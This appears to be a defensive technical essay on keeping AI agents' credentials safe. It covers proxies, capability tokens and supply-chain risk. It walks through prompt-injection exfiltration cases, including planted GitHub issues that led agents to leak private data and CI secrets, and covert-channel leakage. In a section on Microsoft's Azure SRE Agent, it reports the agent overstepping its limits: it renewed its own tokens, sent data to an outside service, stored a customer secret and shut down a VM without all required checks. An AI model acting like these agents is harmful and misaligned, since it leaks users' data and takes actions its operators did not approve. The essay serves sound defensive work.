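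In the first test, the user asked OpenClaw to start a project from a repository that Lasso controlled. The repository's install script sent OpenClaw's configuration file, which held the user's API keys, to Lasso in a GitHub pull request. The script logged in with Lasso's own account, so it didn't need the user's GitHub credentials. In the second test, a malicious package sent the sandbox's recent command history to Lasso's Discord server at regular intervals. The package also altered the file that holds OpenClaw's standing instructions, which would have affected later sessions.

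OpenShell enforced its policy correctly both times, since permitted programs were contacting permitted sites. OpenClaw recognised the first script as malicious only after the file had been sent out.

Lasso reported the findings to NVIDIA, which replied that they were outside the scope of its disclosure programme and that NemoClaw uses OpenShell "to limit the impact of prompt injection scenarios". Pearl disagrees that it limited the impact here. NVIDIA seems right that the enforcement had no bug, but Pearl's result still matters to customers because a sandbox that allows access to GitHub does not protect readable keys inside it.

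The result is a little weaker than Pearl's phrase "default configuration" suggests, because NemoClaw was an early alpha and Lasso made four changes by hand before testing. These included installing GitHub's command-line program and allowing Node.js to contact Discord, which the shipped policy blocked for every program. A user who wanted the Discord integration would have made the same Discord change, and Pearl reports that later versions include it.

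If the proxy had injected the API keys, the configuration file would have contained nothing usable. To keep other files from leaving the same way, the proxy has to stop requests from using the outsider's account. If it decrypts the connection, it can overwrite the Authorization header or discard any credential it didn't supply, as described earlier. Services such as Telegram take a bot's token in the URL, so for these the operator also needs to restrict the path to the operator's own bot.

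In an interview for the bdtechtalks article *How prompt injection broke Nvidia's sandboxed OpenClaw agent*, Pearl proposes judging what each request is for. A filter would track which sensitive files the agent has read and block data derived from a credential file when it is bound for an unrecognised server. If the filter's result is inconclusive, a second model would compare the outgoing data with the user's original request. The filter might well have missed both of Lasso's tests, since GitHub and Discord were permitted. The second model would have had a better chance, because a request for a cryptocurrency price tracker gives no reason to upload the agent's settings. But that model has to read data that an attacker may have written, and it can't assess data that the attacker has encrypted.

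### Secrets posted in public

An attacker doesn't need an account inside the sandbox if the agent will publish the secret itself. Many projects run agents on GitHub Actions, which starts automated jobs in response to events such as a new issue or pull request. The job often holds credentials, and the agent often has permission to comment.

*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how outsiders can take over such jobs. In outline, an outsider writes an issue or comment, the job puts that text into the agent's prompt, and the text leads the agent to post one of the job's credentials in a public reply. The instruction and the stolen credential both travel through GitHub, and a firewall that blocked GitHub would also stop the job from working.

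A job is vulnerable when outsiders' text reaches the prompt, credentials are accessible while the agent runs, and the agent can both read and disclose them. One affected product, Google's action for running its Gemini agent, labelled the text as untrusted and let the agent run only a short list of commands. These measures were not enough because the agent's own process still held the credentials.

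Their automated tool identified 4,174 GitHub workflows that an outsider could hijack, along with eight templates for n8n, another automation platform. These counts cover workflows with the flaw, not known attacks. The workflows use 15 popular actions, including official ones for Claude Code and Gemini. Fendley and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors before publishing. Google fixed the flaw in its action, and GitHub, Google and Anthropic were among the companies that paid bounties.

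SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that one of the researchers, Aonan Guan, also confirmed the attack on GitHub's Copilot agent. GitHub had added environment variable filtering, secret scanning and network restrictions as extra protections for that agent. In an account reposted by ThreatCluster, Guan reports getting past all three.

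Ganesan traces the incident partly to secrets that were lying within the agent's reach. With injection, the agent could have posted only a placeholder. Ghosh's example workflow for GitHub Actions also divides the work into three jobs:

- The sandbox is the only place where agent code runs while a model key is present.
- Code that the agent has written runs in a job without secrets.
- The job that can write to the repository runs none of the repository's code.

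Asking a maintainer to start the agent by hand offers only limited protection. Fendley and colleagues point out that a comment can contain text the maintainer doesn't notice, and that its author may edit it after the maintainer has checked it. The job should give the agent a saved copy of exactly what the maintainer saw.

None of this stops an agent from posting private source code in a public comment. Overwriting the Authorization header doesn't stop this either, because the operator's own account can normally comment on any public repository. The operator can limit the token to named repositories, allow only the API paths that the job needs, or hold public comments until a person has read them.

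### How little capacity a key needs

In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the general problem when he asked whether a customer could let a service process confidential data and be sure that the service's owner learned none of it. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) retells his example, in which the owner has to receive a bill and the service can hide information in the exact amount. This is a covert channel, a way to communicate through something that isn't meant to carry messages. Having the customer calculate the bill would remove it. Lampson suspected that nobody could find and remove every such channel even in a moderately complicated system, and advised limiting how much information the remaining ones could carry.

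An agent can hide information in its requests in many ways. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, lists the time between requests, the length of an output, the choice of whether to make a call, and the choice among acceptable wordings. The design sends requests in fixed time windows, pads outputs to standard sizes, limits sensitive outputs to fixed templates and restricts the rate of calls. Its stated aim is to make these channels slow enough to monitor, not to eliminate them.

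Slowing a channel protects large files far better than it protects keys. If each request can carry c hidden bits, n requests can carry at most n × c bits. A string of k characters, each chosen at random from 62 letters and digits, contains k × log₂ 62 bits, or about 5.95k bits.

| Data | Information | Requests needed at 1 bit each | Requests needed at 8 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
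| Four-digit PIN | 13.3 bits | 14 | 2 |
| Random 128-bit key | 128 bits | 128 | 16 |
| GitHub token, 36 letters or digits after the prefix | At most 214.4 bits | 215 | 27 |
| 10 MB of compressed source code | 80 million bits | 80 million | 10 million |

An agent that made 1,000 requests a day and hid one bit in each could leak the GitHub token in a little over five hours, but the source code would take about 219 years.

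Assuming that each request can leak only one bit is also optimistic for the defender. That limit might be realistic for a typed action that closes a numbered ticket, but a single free-text comment can hold the whole token.

Schroeder de Witt argues that AI agents make Lampson's advice less useful because they can work out which small fact would do the most damage and use the whole channel to send it, whereas an ordinary program has no reason to pick a customer's credit score over any other part of the record. But ordinary programs can also target credentials, as Shai-Hulud does by looking for keys. The conclusion still stands, and Schroeder de Witt turns it into a test that operators can use. If a sender chooses well what to leak, limiting a channel prevents harm only when the remaining capacity is smaller than the most damaging piece of information.

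Expiry helps a token pass that test. At 1,000 one-bit requests a day, about 42 bits can leak in an hour. If the GitHub token in the table was fully random and lasted an hour, a thief would still have about 172 bits to guess when it expired. A permanent token would fail the test if the agent ran for long enough, however slow the channel.

Stronger isolation doesn't remove the limit. *Airlock* (2026) describes a sandbox for containing an agent that has already taken over its virtual machine, including the kernel. The paper claims only that the sandbox minimises covert channels with the host, and it excludes misuse of authorized remote services from its guarantees. Users still have to decide which secrets to put in the virtual machine, and a key kept outside it can't leak through any of these channels.

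## Misusing a credential without holding it

An attacker can steal a company's private code without holding its GitHub token by getting an agent to fetch the code and post it somewhere public on GitHub. The proxy adds the token to both requests. Every defence described so far can work correctly without stopping this attack. The token stays on the host machine, the requests go to GitHub, which is the host the token is bound to, and the leak scanner finds no secret in them.

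### The argument and its gap

The case for credential injection rests on four premises:

1. Text from strangers can steer an agent.
2. A steered agent can send out whatever it can read.
3. A component outside the agent can use a credential for it.
4. That component sends the credential only where its owner intended.

If strangers can steer the agent and it can send out what it reads, any key it can read is at risk. The operator can take the key away from the agent without stopping the work, because another component can use the key instead. If that component sends the key only to the right place, the key is hard to steal.

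The claim about steering seems well supported. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database can keep commands apart from data, so data never runs as a command. An LLM only predicts the next token from all the text before it, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Sending the key only to the right place takes much more engineering, as the flaws in redirects and host checks showed.

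The premises don't establish that the account is safe, because they don't establish that the component refuses every request the owner wouldn't want. The first premise is a reason to doubt that it does, since a steered agent writes the requests.

Ubl and Arora concede that an injecting proxy prevents exfiltration of the key but not misuse while the system is running. The attacker can't use the key elsewhere, has to work through the agent, and loses access when the operator stops the sandbox. These limits are a real gain, but deleting a database may take only one request.

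### Hardy's confused deputy

Security engineers call a program in the proxy's position a confused deputy, after Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler was in a directory called SYSX and had permission to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

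The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Checking file names didn't solve this, because some users might have good reason to write to SYSX and the list of files to protect would keep growing. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

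Hardy's solution was a capability, here a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user who wants debugging output in some file gives the compiler a capability for that file. A user without access to the billing file cannot give the compiler a capability for it.

A proxy that injects credentials by destination has much the same problem as the compiler. Agent code names a repository in the path, as the user named a file, and the proxy supplies the authority. GitHub allows the request because the token's owner may read that repository. Neither GitHub nor the proxy can tell whether the owner or a stranger's bug report prompted the request. A placeholder doesn't help, because it only selects the token, and agent code still writes the repository's name in the path as ordinary text.

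An agent is harder to fix than a compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which writes were for statistics and could attach the right capability to each. An LLM can't reliably tell the user's request from the stranger's text, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Something outside the model has to choose the authority, preferably before the model reads anything untrusted. In Ubl and Arora's example, a support agent working on one customer's case should get a tool that reaches only that customer's data, rather than one that takes a customer ID, because injected text could change the ID.

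### One token for every repository

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates a confused deputy attack on the researchers' own test repositories. In the demonstration, a user had connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's official MCP server. The user had several private repositories and one public one, a Pacman game, where anyone could file an issue.

The researchers filed an issue containing instructions to the agent. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the planted one, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public repository. The pull request included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

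Ganesan says the root cause was a single token that covered every repository the user could reach. The attack didn't need the token's value. It used the server's normal tools, and the reads and the write all went to GitHub, so moving the token behind an injecting proxy would not have stopped it. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, describes the conditions behind such attacks as a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Injection removes the credential from the private data the agent can access, but all three conditions remain.

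Later in 2025, GitHub added secret scanning to the server for tool calls that involve public repositories (GitHub, 2025). The scan would catch a token in a pull request but not a salary, because a salary doesn't look like a credential. GitHub then added a lockdown mode, which hides text in a public repository from the agent if the person who wrote it can't push code there (GitHub, 2025).

Lockdown mode would have hidden the planted issue, so Invariant Labs' claim that GitHub couldn't solve the problem with server changes alone now looks slightly too pessimistic. But the mode also hides every genuine bug report from outsiders, and sorting those reports is one of the main reasons to run an agent on a public project.

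The mode itself later had a confused deputy flaw, which is listed in GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026). When users shared a server over HTTP, it ran the mode's permission queries for all of them with the credentials of whoever had connected first.

### "Nothing to leak"

Injection keeps the agent from leaking the key, but the agent can still leak other information. The pull request in the GitHub demonstration leaked a lot of other information without exposing the key. Vendors often describe injection as if protecting the key were enough. Infisical's *Agent Proxy* says that the agent never saw the key, "so there is nothing to leak".

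Onyx, another vendor, goes further and wrongly claims that an agent can't "misuse" credentials it doesn't possess. Onyx's own design pauses consequential actions, such as sending an email, until a person approves them, which would be unnecessary if the agent couldn't misuse the account. DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* more carefully describes the remaining danger as attempted misuse that "scope and policy can still catch", so the protection depends on how good the scope and policy are.

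Kenney and colleagues also sell a vault, but they conclude that it is "necessary rather than sufficient". They scored eight threats before and after adding it, multiplying two ratings from 1 to 5, apparently for likelihood and impact:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Credential sent to the wrong origin | 20 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
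| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |

These are expert ratings, not measurements. They rank threats without measuring the distance between them, so a drop from 25 to 12 doesn't mean the vault halves the risk. The change for an over-privileged connector amounts to lowering one rating from 4 to 3. That small change makes sense because a token with write access keeps it after moving into a vault.

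The score of 12 for prompt injection is harder to justify. The only two whole numbers up to 5 that multiply to 12 are 3 and 4, so the likelihood and impact ratings must both have fallen from 5. The impact plausibly falls when the agent has no key to give away, but a vault doesn't make a model less likely to follow injected instructions. If the likelihood had stayed at 5, the score would be a multiple of 5, perhaps 15 or 20.

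Prompt injection and connector misconfiguration have the highest scores left once the vault is in place. Kenney and colleagues also write that these two scores fall least, but by their own figures prompt injection drops 13 points, more than several other threats, while connector misconfiguration drops only 3. They suggest running an established prompt-injection benchmark against an agent behind a vault, which would replace these guesses with a measurement.

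### Limits on what a request may do

The usual replies to this problem restrict what the credential can do or which requests the proxy will authenticate. For an agent that works on GitHub, they compare as follows:

| Limit | Misuse it stops | Misuse it leaves | Work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token for one repository | Access to any other private repository | Anything the token permits in that one | Changes that span repositories |
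| Separate read and write identities | Writes by a session with only the read identity | Leaks from a session that can use both | Tasks that alternate between reading and writing |
| Rules on method and path | Operations off the list, such as deleting a repository | Harmful content in a permitted call | New kinds of call, until someone adds a rule |
| Rate limit | Floods of issues, bulk deletion | One harmful request | Large legitimate jobs |
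| Human approval | Actions the reviewer recognises as wrong | Actions approved out of habit | Anything that can't wait for a person |

A token limited to the Pacman repository would have stopped the GitHub demonstration. Invariant Labs argues that such permissions can be too rigid and instead proposes a rule that, once the agent has used one repository in a session, blocks calls to any other. Invariant Labs sells software that can enforce this rule. The agent can still work in any repository, but a developer who wants to change a library and a program that depends on it, in separate repositories, needs two sessions. An agent whose memory lasts between sessions could also carry private data from one to the next.

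Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing. The separation gives limited protection if an agent can use both identities in one session, because it can read private code with one and publish it with the other.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how its Agentic Workflows, which run agents as automated jobs, separate the agent from write access. The agent can read from GitHub but can only queue its writes. After it exits, other software discards any operation that the workflow's author hasn't allowed, enforces a cap such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links. A separate job with write permission then carries out the remaining operations. One drawback is that the agent can't open a pull request, see the tests fail and fix the pull request in the same run.

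According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a run can create one issue by default, and one pull request if the workflow allows them. This cap works well against GitHub's main example of misuse, an agent that floods maintainers with pointless issues. But a single issue is enough to publish someone's salary, and a filter for secrets isn't designed to remove it. The queue doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews the result either, because some configurations publish content or merge pull requests automatically. The agent's read access therefore still has to be narrow.

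Rules on method and path work best with services that use GET for reading and other methods for changes. But GitHub's GraphQL interface normally uses POST requests to the same path for both reads and writes. A proxy has to parse the query to tell them apart, or block the interface.

Human approval covers cases that no rule anticipated, but people tire of it. Claude Desktop asks before each tool call by default, and Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Reviewers also need to see the text of a pull request, because a request to open one in the Pacman repository looks routine without it. Kenney and colleagues would reserve approval for actions such as deletions, money transfers, publication outside the company, bulk exports and changes to production systems. That seems about right, since people are more likely to read prompts if they see only a few each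 day.

David C passes on a simpler rule from an online discussion, that an LLM's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. After reading a stranger's issue, an agent could do only what that stranger could do, which doesn't include opening private repositories. It could still propose a fix for a maintainer to review, so the rule blocks less of the agent's useful work than lockdown mode does.

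If the agent had read the private repositories before the issue, their contents would already be in its context. Its reduced privileges would still let it leak them, because anyone can comment on a public repository. Preventing this requires either a second rule that keeps private data out of public posts or a session that starts without access to private data.

### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in cloud systems and can repair them, so it needs permission to restart or shut down machines that people depend on. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering.) Two Microsoft engineers, Mehta and Agarwal, describe what a year of running it taught them in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026). Four failures changed the design, and none of them involved an attacker:

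- When its GitHub token expired during an early test, the agent found the login procedure in its own source code, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to disk.
- The agent had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the internet.
- It came across a customer's credential in a repository, repeated it in its report and stored it in long-term memory, along with a reminder not to use it.
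- It had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut a machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one where this had been safe.

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox addresses the expired token case, and blocking unknown destinations addresses the screenshot case. For the memorised credential, Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it. None of these would have protected the virtual machine, because the agent used its own valid authority to take the wrong action.

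Microsoft's current injection design is stricter than an ordinary placeholder. Programs such as Git receive a handle that works for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. This comes close to Hardy's capability, because the handle carries the permission and limits what it applies to. A malicious package running beside Git can't use a handle for pushing to one repository to reach another, even though both are on github.com. But a steered agent can start a new tool call and, if policy allows it, get a new handle.

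Microsoft claims in its security documentation that its measures make credential theft "structurally impossible". In the same documentation, it describes a separate service that issues a short-lived token to the tool's process, but later says that tool code never handles tokens. If the earlier description is accurate for any tool, code in that tool's process could copy a working token.

Microsoft limits what the agent can do with its authority. The agent can read freely, but a person must approve every change, and it can't delete anything. Mehta and Agarwal call this safe but don't want to keep it, because a person who approves every meaningful action is still operating the system "one click at a time". They are building a separate guard that scores each proposed action by the operation, its target and the evidence for it. The guard could let the agent restart a test machine that has stopped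 responding, but it would hold an action with a missing safety check for review.

The guard directly addresses the virtual-machine failure, since two of the five checks had no result. The engineers describe it as the least settled part of the design and give no error rates for it. Some of the evidence will come from logs, which an attacker may be able to write to. For shutdowns, a fixed rule that blocks the operation unless all five checks have succeeded would be easier to trust, but someone has to write such a rule for every operation that needs one.

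Approval also works only if every route to an action requires it. The agent shut down the virtual machine by a path the approval policy didn't intercept, and Microsoft recently closed another gap that let a different execution channel perform a blocked action. Permissions set at the cloud service don't have this weakness, because they apply whichever tool makes the request.

Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two starting permission levels. With Reader, the agent can diagnose problems, and an administrator can lend it their own permissions for a single action. Privileged also lets it change resources. A customer can add roles later but can't remove individual permissions, only access to a whole group of resources, so starting with Reader and adding what the agent needs seems better. The customer should also check the run mode. Mehta and Agarwal describe approval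 for every change, but Microsoft's documentation also lists an Autonomous mode, in which the agent uses its own identity directly.

A shared agent can be a confused deputy between colleagues as well. Someone with few permissions could ask it to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves, or teach it something that it later applies while working for an administrator. Microsoft's rule is that the agent may narrow the authority of the person asking but never widen it. Before the model starts reasoning, each person's role determines which tools, memory and credentials are available.

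The permissions documentation describes a looser check. The agent first checks whether its own identity has the necessary role, and uses a person's permissions only if it doesn't. If that description is accurate, only the product's separate user roles and its approval step limit what a Privileged agent does for a user. The user's own cloud permissions don't, so a customer who chooses Privileged also has to decide carefully who may give the agent instructions.

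## Attacks on the component that holds the secrets

Credential injection moves all of the agent's keys into another program, which also reads decrypted traffic and parses requests from untrusted code. Jin and colleagues call their own broker a "high-value target". An attacker who takes over such a program can use every account whose keys it holds, without having to steer an agent.

LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, has had this problem several times in 2026. It stores an organisation's keys for many model providers and uses them to forward model calls, roughly as an injecting proxy does for an agent's other requests. According to The Hacker News (2026), an attacker who fully compromises the gateway gets every provider key, the key that decrypts stored credentials, and all prompts and responses.

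### Theft from a central store

Hugging Face hosts small web applications called Spaces and stores the API keys they use. In its 2024 *Space secrets leak disclosure*, the company reported unauthorized access to the Spaces platform and said it suspected that someone had accessed some of those secrets. As Kenney and colleagues point out, this doesn't establish that the intruder took every secret or misused any.

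Hugging Face revoked a number of its own tokens that were among the secrets and advised users to replace any key or token. A platform can't normally revoke keys that other companies issued, so users had to revoke those themselves. Hugging Face also removed tokens that belonged to whole organisations and began using a key management service, a separate system that controls encryption keys. Such a service protects the data in a copied database, but it helps less against an attacker who controls a program with permission to decrypt.

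LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but keys in its configuration file or environment variables are in plain text. In April 2026, the code that checks a caller's own key had a flaw. Dholakia and Jaffer explain in *Security Update* that a crafted Authorization header could reach a database query before the gateway had authenticated the caller. SecurityWeek reports that attacks targeting the tables that hold API keys and provider credentials began 36 hours after the advisory appeared in GitHub's database.

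LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.83.7. An operator can limit the damage from the next one by having the gateway accept connections only from the sandboxes it serves. Checking callers through a database account that can't read the provider credentials would also help.

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Weird Machine Compositors*, found a related weakness in the automation platform n8n. The platform runs short expressions written by users as code in a restricted environment. But the same process holds the stored credentials and the one key that decrypts them, so code that escapes the restrictions can read all the credentials. They found several escapes within three months, and n8n patched them.

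They recommend allowing only a short list of language features instead of blocking dangerous ones, since a blocklist falls behind as the language grows. That should make escapes rarer. Moving the credentials to a separate process seems at least as important, because a single missed feature would no longer expose the whole store.

Storing fewer secrets also limits what an attacker can steal. In Tracekit Box, the operator supplies secrets for each box, and Ghosh says that none of the program's saved files contains a secret value. Someone who copied those files would get no keys, though an attacker inside the running program could still take the ones in use.

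### A compromised dependency in the gateway

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. The malware searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and sent them to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

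The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build system. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, identify three contributing causes:

- All the build steps shared one environment.
- That environment contained long-lived publishing credentials.
- LiteLLM had not fixed the scanner to a known version, so it installed a compromised one.

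The scanner could therefore read credentials it didn't need. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies. But PyPI (2026) estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest.

LiteLLM responded by separating its build steps, signing its Docker images and moving to short-lived publishing credentials, but in October it published malware again. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces this compromise to a master key that LiteLLM had committed to a public repository in May.

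The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) gives details from the company's analysis. The key opened an internal platform for running agents. LiteLLM noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked this one. On 10 October the attacker used it to reach the platform and take an unrestricted GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. With that token, the attacker stole two engineers' tokens, then triggered the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed a rule that required approval from a particular device.

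An agent platform held a token with far more authority than it needed to open pull requests, and anyone with the master key could extract the token. This is close to the arrangement that credential injection is meant to replace.

The March fixes didn't prevent this because the attacker controlled the release process itself. Short-lived publishing credentials leave nothing to steal between releases, but a hijacked release job still receives one. This time, the official Docker images were also unsafe. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the malware ran whenever Python started, even if the application never loaded LiteLLM.

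Waiting before installing new versions would have worked in both cases. In October the bad release stayed on PyPI for less than two hours and in the Docker registries for about two and a half, so a one-day delay would have avoided it. The operator needs an exception for security fixes because attackers used the April flaw so quickly. Docker users should also specify an image by its cryptographic hash, because the attacker replaced the images behind tags such as "latest" and "main-stable".

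The gateway also needs its own allowlist. The gateway normally contacts a few model providers and a database, so a rule limiting it to those would have blocked the address used in March, but it would not have blocked uploads through a permitted provider.

Using fewer dependencies gives attackers fewer ways in. Tracekit Box has two third-party Go dependencies, and Ghosh wrote its proxy and most of its parsers using only Go's standard library. The drawback is more original code, which is where fuzzing found the flaws described earlier.

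The gateway sees decrypted traffic, so its logs can become another store of secrets. Help Net Security reports that Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in a response body, so a gateway that logged those bodies also saved the token. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authorization headers, cookies, secrets in query strings and signed links from logs, but keeping the connector's name and the policy decision, which are usually enough for an investigation.

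### Configuration that sends keys elsewhere

An attacker can get a key without reading the store by changing the address the gateway sends it to. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes two flaws found by the security company Check Point. One let any gateway user send authenticated requests, including the provider key, to a server of their choice. The other let users with read-only access reach administrative functions and change the gateway's core configuration. LiteLLM has fixed both flaws.

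Permission to change a key's destination is therefore nearly as powerful as permission to read the key. A gateway should give both permissions to the same few people. It could also require anyone who changes a key's destination to re-enter the key, so that an attacker with a stolen administrator session couldn't redirect stored keys.

An agent may be able to change the proxy's settings without attacking the proxy itself. Tracekit Box can read its settings from tkbox.yaml, and an agent working on a project could propose a change to that file that adds a host to a secret's list of trusted hosts. If someone accepted the change, the next run would trust the new host. Tracekit Box won't copy changes to tkbox.yaml out of the virtual machine unless the operator explicitly allows changes to sensitive files. The same rule covers automated build jobs and several files that run commands when a developer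 opens a project.

Ghosh applies a stricter rule to software on the host that starts boxes through MCP. That software can choose a shorter allowlist or lower resource limits than the operator set, but it can't add hosts, secrets or environment variables. Keeping the settings outside the project folder would be even simpler, since the agent's patch then couldn't include them.

### Agent code running as the proxy's own user

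Operating systems protect users from each other much better than they protect one user's programs from each other. If the agent and proxy run under the same account, agent code may be able to read the proxy's files, stop the proxy, or start another copy of it with different settings. On some systems, agent code can also read the proxy's memory. Plan 9 prevented this for factotum.

A broker like CapSeal's can reliably learn the caller's account from the operating system, but every program the user runs runs under that same account. Checking which program is calling offers limited protection, because agent code could start an approved program and control it.

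In Tracekit Box, the program that manages boxes accepts commands from any process running as the same user. An agent inside a box can't reach it, but an agent on the host with shell access could ignore the MCP restrictions and approve its own connections. Ghosh acknowledges this limit and advises running the host agent as a different user.

A separate account is the minimum protection for a proxy on a laptop, and running the agent in a virtual machine is better. Neither helps once an attacker has administrator rights on the host. Jin and colleagues exclude that case from CapSeal's guarantees, because such an attacker can read the broker's memory or replace its program.

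### Making a stolen credential worth less

Regular rotation, meaning replacing a key and cancelling the old one, limits how long a stolen copy works. If a key lasts for time T and a thief copies it at a random point in that time, the chance that the copy still works when first used after a delay d is 1 − d/T, or zero if d is longer than T.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the October attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials within about four and a half hours of uploading the malware. With d set to 4.5 hours:

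| Lifetime of the credential | Chance that it still works |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0% |
| 1 day | 81% |
| 90 days | 99.8% |

Daily rotation would do little against a thief this fast, and a thief who automated the process could also beat an hourly limit. But the master key that LiteLLM exposed on 27 May still worked 136 days later, so even a 90-day limit would have cancelled it in time. Kenney and colleagues recommend rehearsing rotation and revocation before an incident.

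Workload identity replaces the stored key with a short-lived token, which a service issues after the platform running a program confirms the program's identity. Only the proxy should have this identity. If agent code can also request the token, it has the ambient identity that credential injection is supposed to remove. An attacker who controls the proxy can still keep requesting new tokens.

DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, addresses copied tokens. It is an extension to OAuth that binds a token to a key held by the client:

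1. The client creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it requests an access token, it signs a short proof with the private key. The authorization server binds the token to the matching public key.
3. For each request to the service, the client signs a new proof containing the method, the address without its query string, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The service checks that the proof matches the request, is recent and comes from the key bound to the token.

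With DPoP, a token copied from a log is useless without the private key. A thief who can also copy the key from the same machine can use the token, so the key should be kept in hardware that doesn't allow it to be exported, such as a computer's security chip. DPoP works only with services that support it, and it doesn't protect ordinary API keys.

| Measure | What a thief gets by copying the proxy's files | What an attacker inside the running proxy can do |
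|---|---|---|
| Rotation | A key that works until the next change | Read each new key |
| Workload identity | At most a short-lived token | Request more tokens |
| DPoP with the key in a file | The token and the key to use it | The same |
| DPoP with the key in hardware | A token that doesn't work elsewhere | Make requests until the operator removes the attacker |

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan combines several of these measures in the Agent Authenticator, the design for agent logins introduced earlier. It adapts passkeys, the key pairs that people use instead of passwords, for programs that work without a person present. The authenticator runs separately from the agent and creates a different hardware key for each agent and service. Even if an attacker could steal the key for one service, it would give no access to another.

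To enrol an agent, the authenticator gives the service the new public key and evidence of how it protects the private key. A person then reads a plain-language version of the mandate and signs it with their own passkey. At each login, the authenticator signs only if the mandate permits the action. If the service accepts the signature, it issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key with DPoP.

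Hardware differs between machines, so the design reduces it to four assurance levels:

| Level | Where the keys are |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Ordinary software |
| AL1 | The operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or cloud workload identity alone |
| AL2 | Dedicated security hardware |
| AL3 | A trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code |

A service could then require, for example, AL2 and a person's approval before an agent publishes a package.

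Ganesan expects the design to block three of five past incidents, including Nx and Shai-Hulud, and to contain the other two. The design has no full implementation, performance measurements or user studies. Blocking Nx depends on developers having no credentials left on disk, which would require every service they use to accept the new login. For services that don't, the authenticator obtains ordinary tokens through a broker, which reintroduces the central store.

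The check on which process may request a signature also has a gap. The authenticator signs only for processes it launched or their descendants, which excludes malware that arrived some other way. A malicious package that the agent installs would probably pass, because it would run as a descendant. The hardware would still keep it from copying the key, and the mandate would limit what it could request. Ganesan's requirement for human approval of risky actions therefore matters more than the process check.

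### What a trusted execution environment adds

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose memory the operating system can't normally read. The processor can also produce a signed measurement of the software running there, a process called remote attestation. Jin and colleagues propose moving CapSeal's key handling and policy decisions into a trusted execution environment, which would protect them from an attacker with administrator rights on the host. Their prototype doesn't include this, so their tests don't cover it.

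Attestation can also control access to the keys. A separate key service releases them only to a broker whose measurement matches an approved version. An attacker who replaced the broker's program would change the measurement, so the service would not release the keys.

The same check would stop an automatic update to a poisoned version, as long as a person has to approve each new measurement. If that person approved the poisoned version, attestation would succeed and the malware would receive the keys. The approved measurement should also cover the configuration, or an attacker could redirect the program's requests without changing the program itself.

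The protected area doesn't fix bugs in the code it runs. A flaw like F3 in Tracekit Box's proxy could still send a key to the wrong place, and a steered agent could still request anything the policy allows. The operator also has to trust the hardware manufacturer, whose keys authenticate the measurement. The extra protection seems most worthwhile when the broker runs on a machine that someone else administers.
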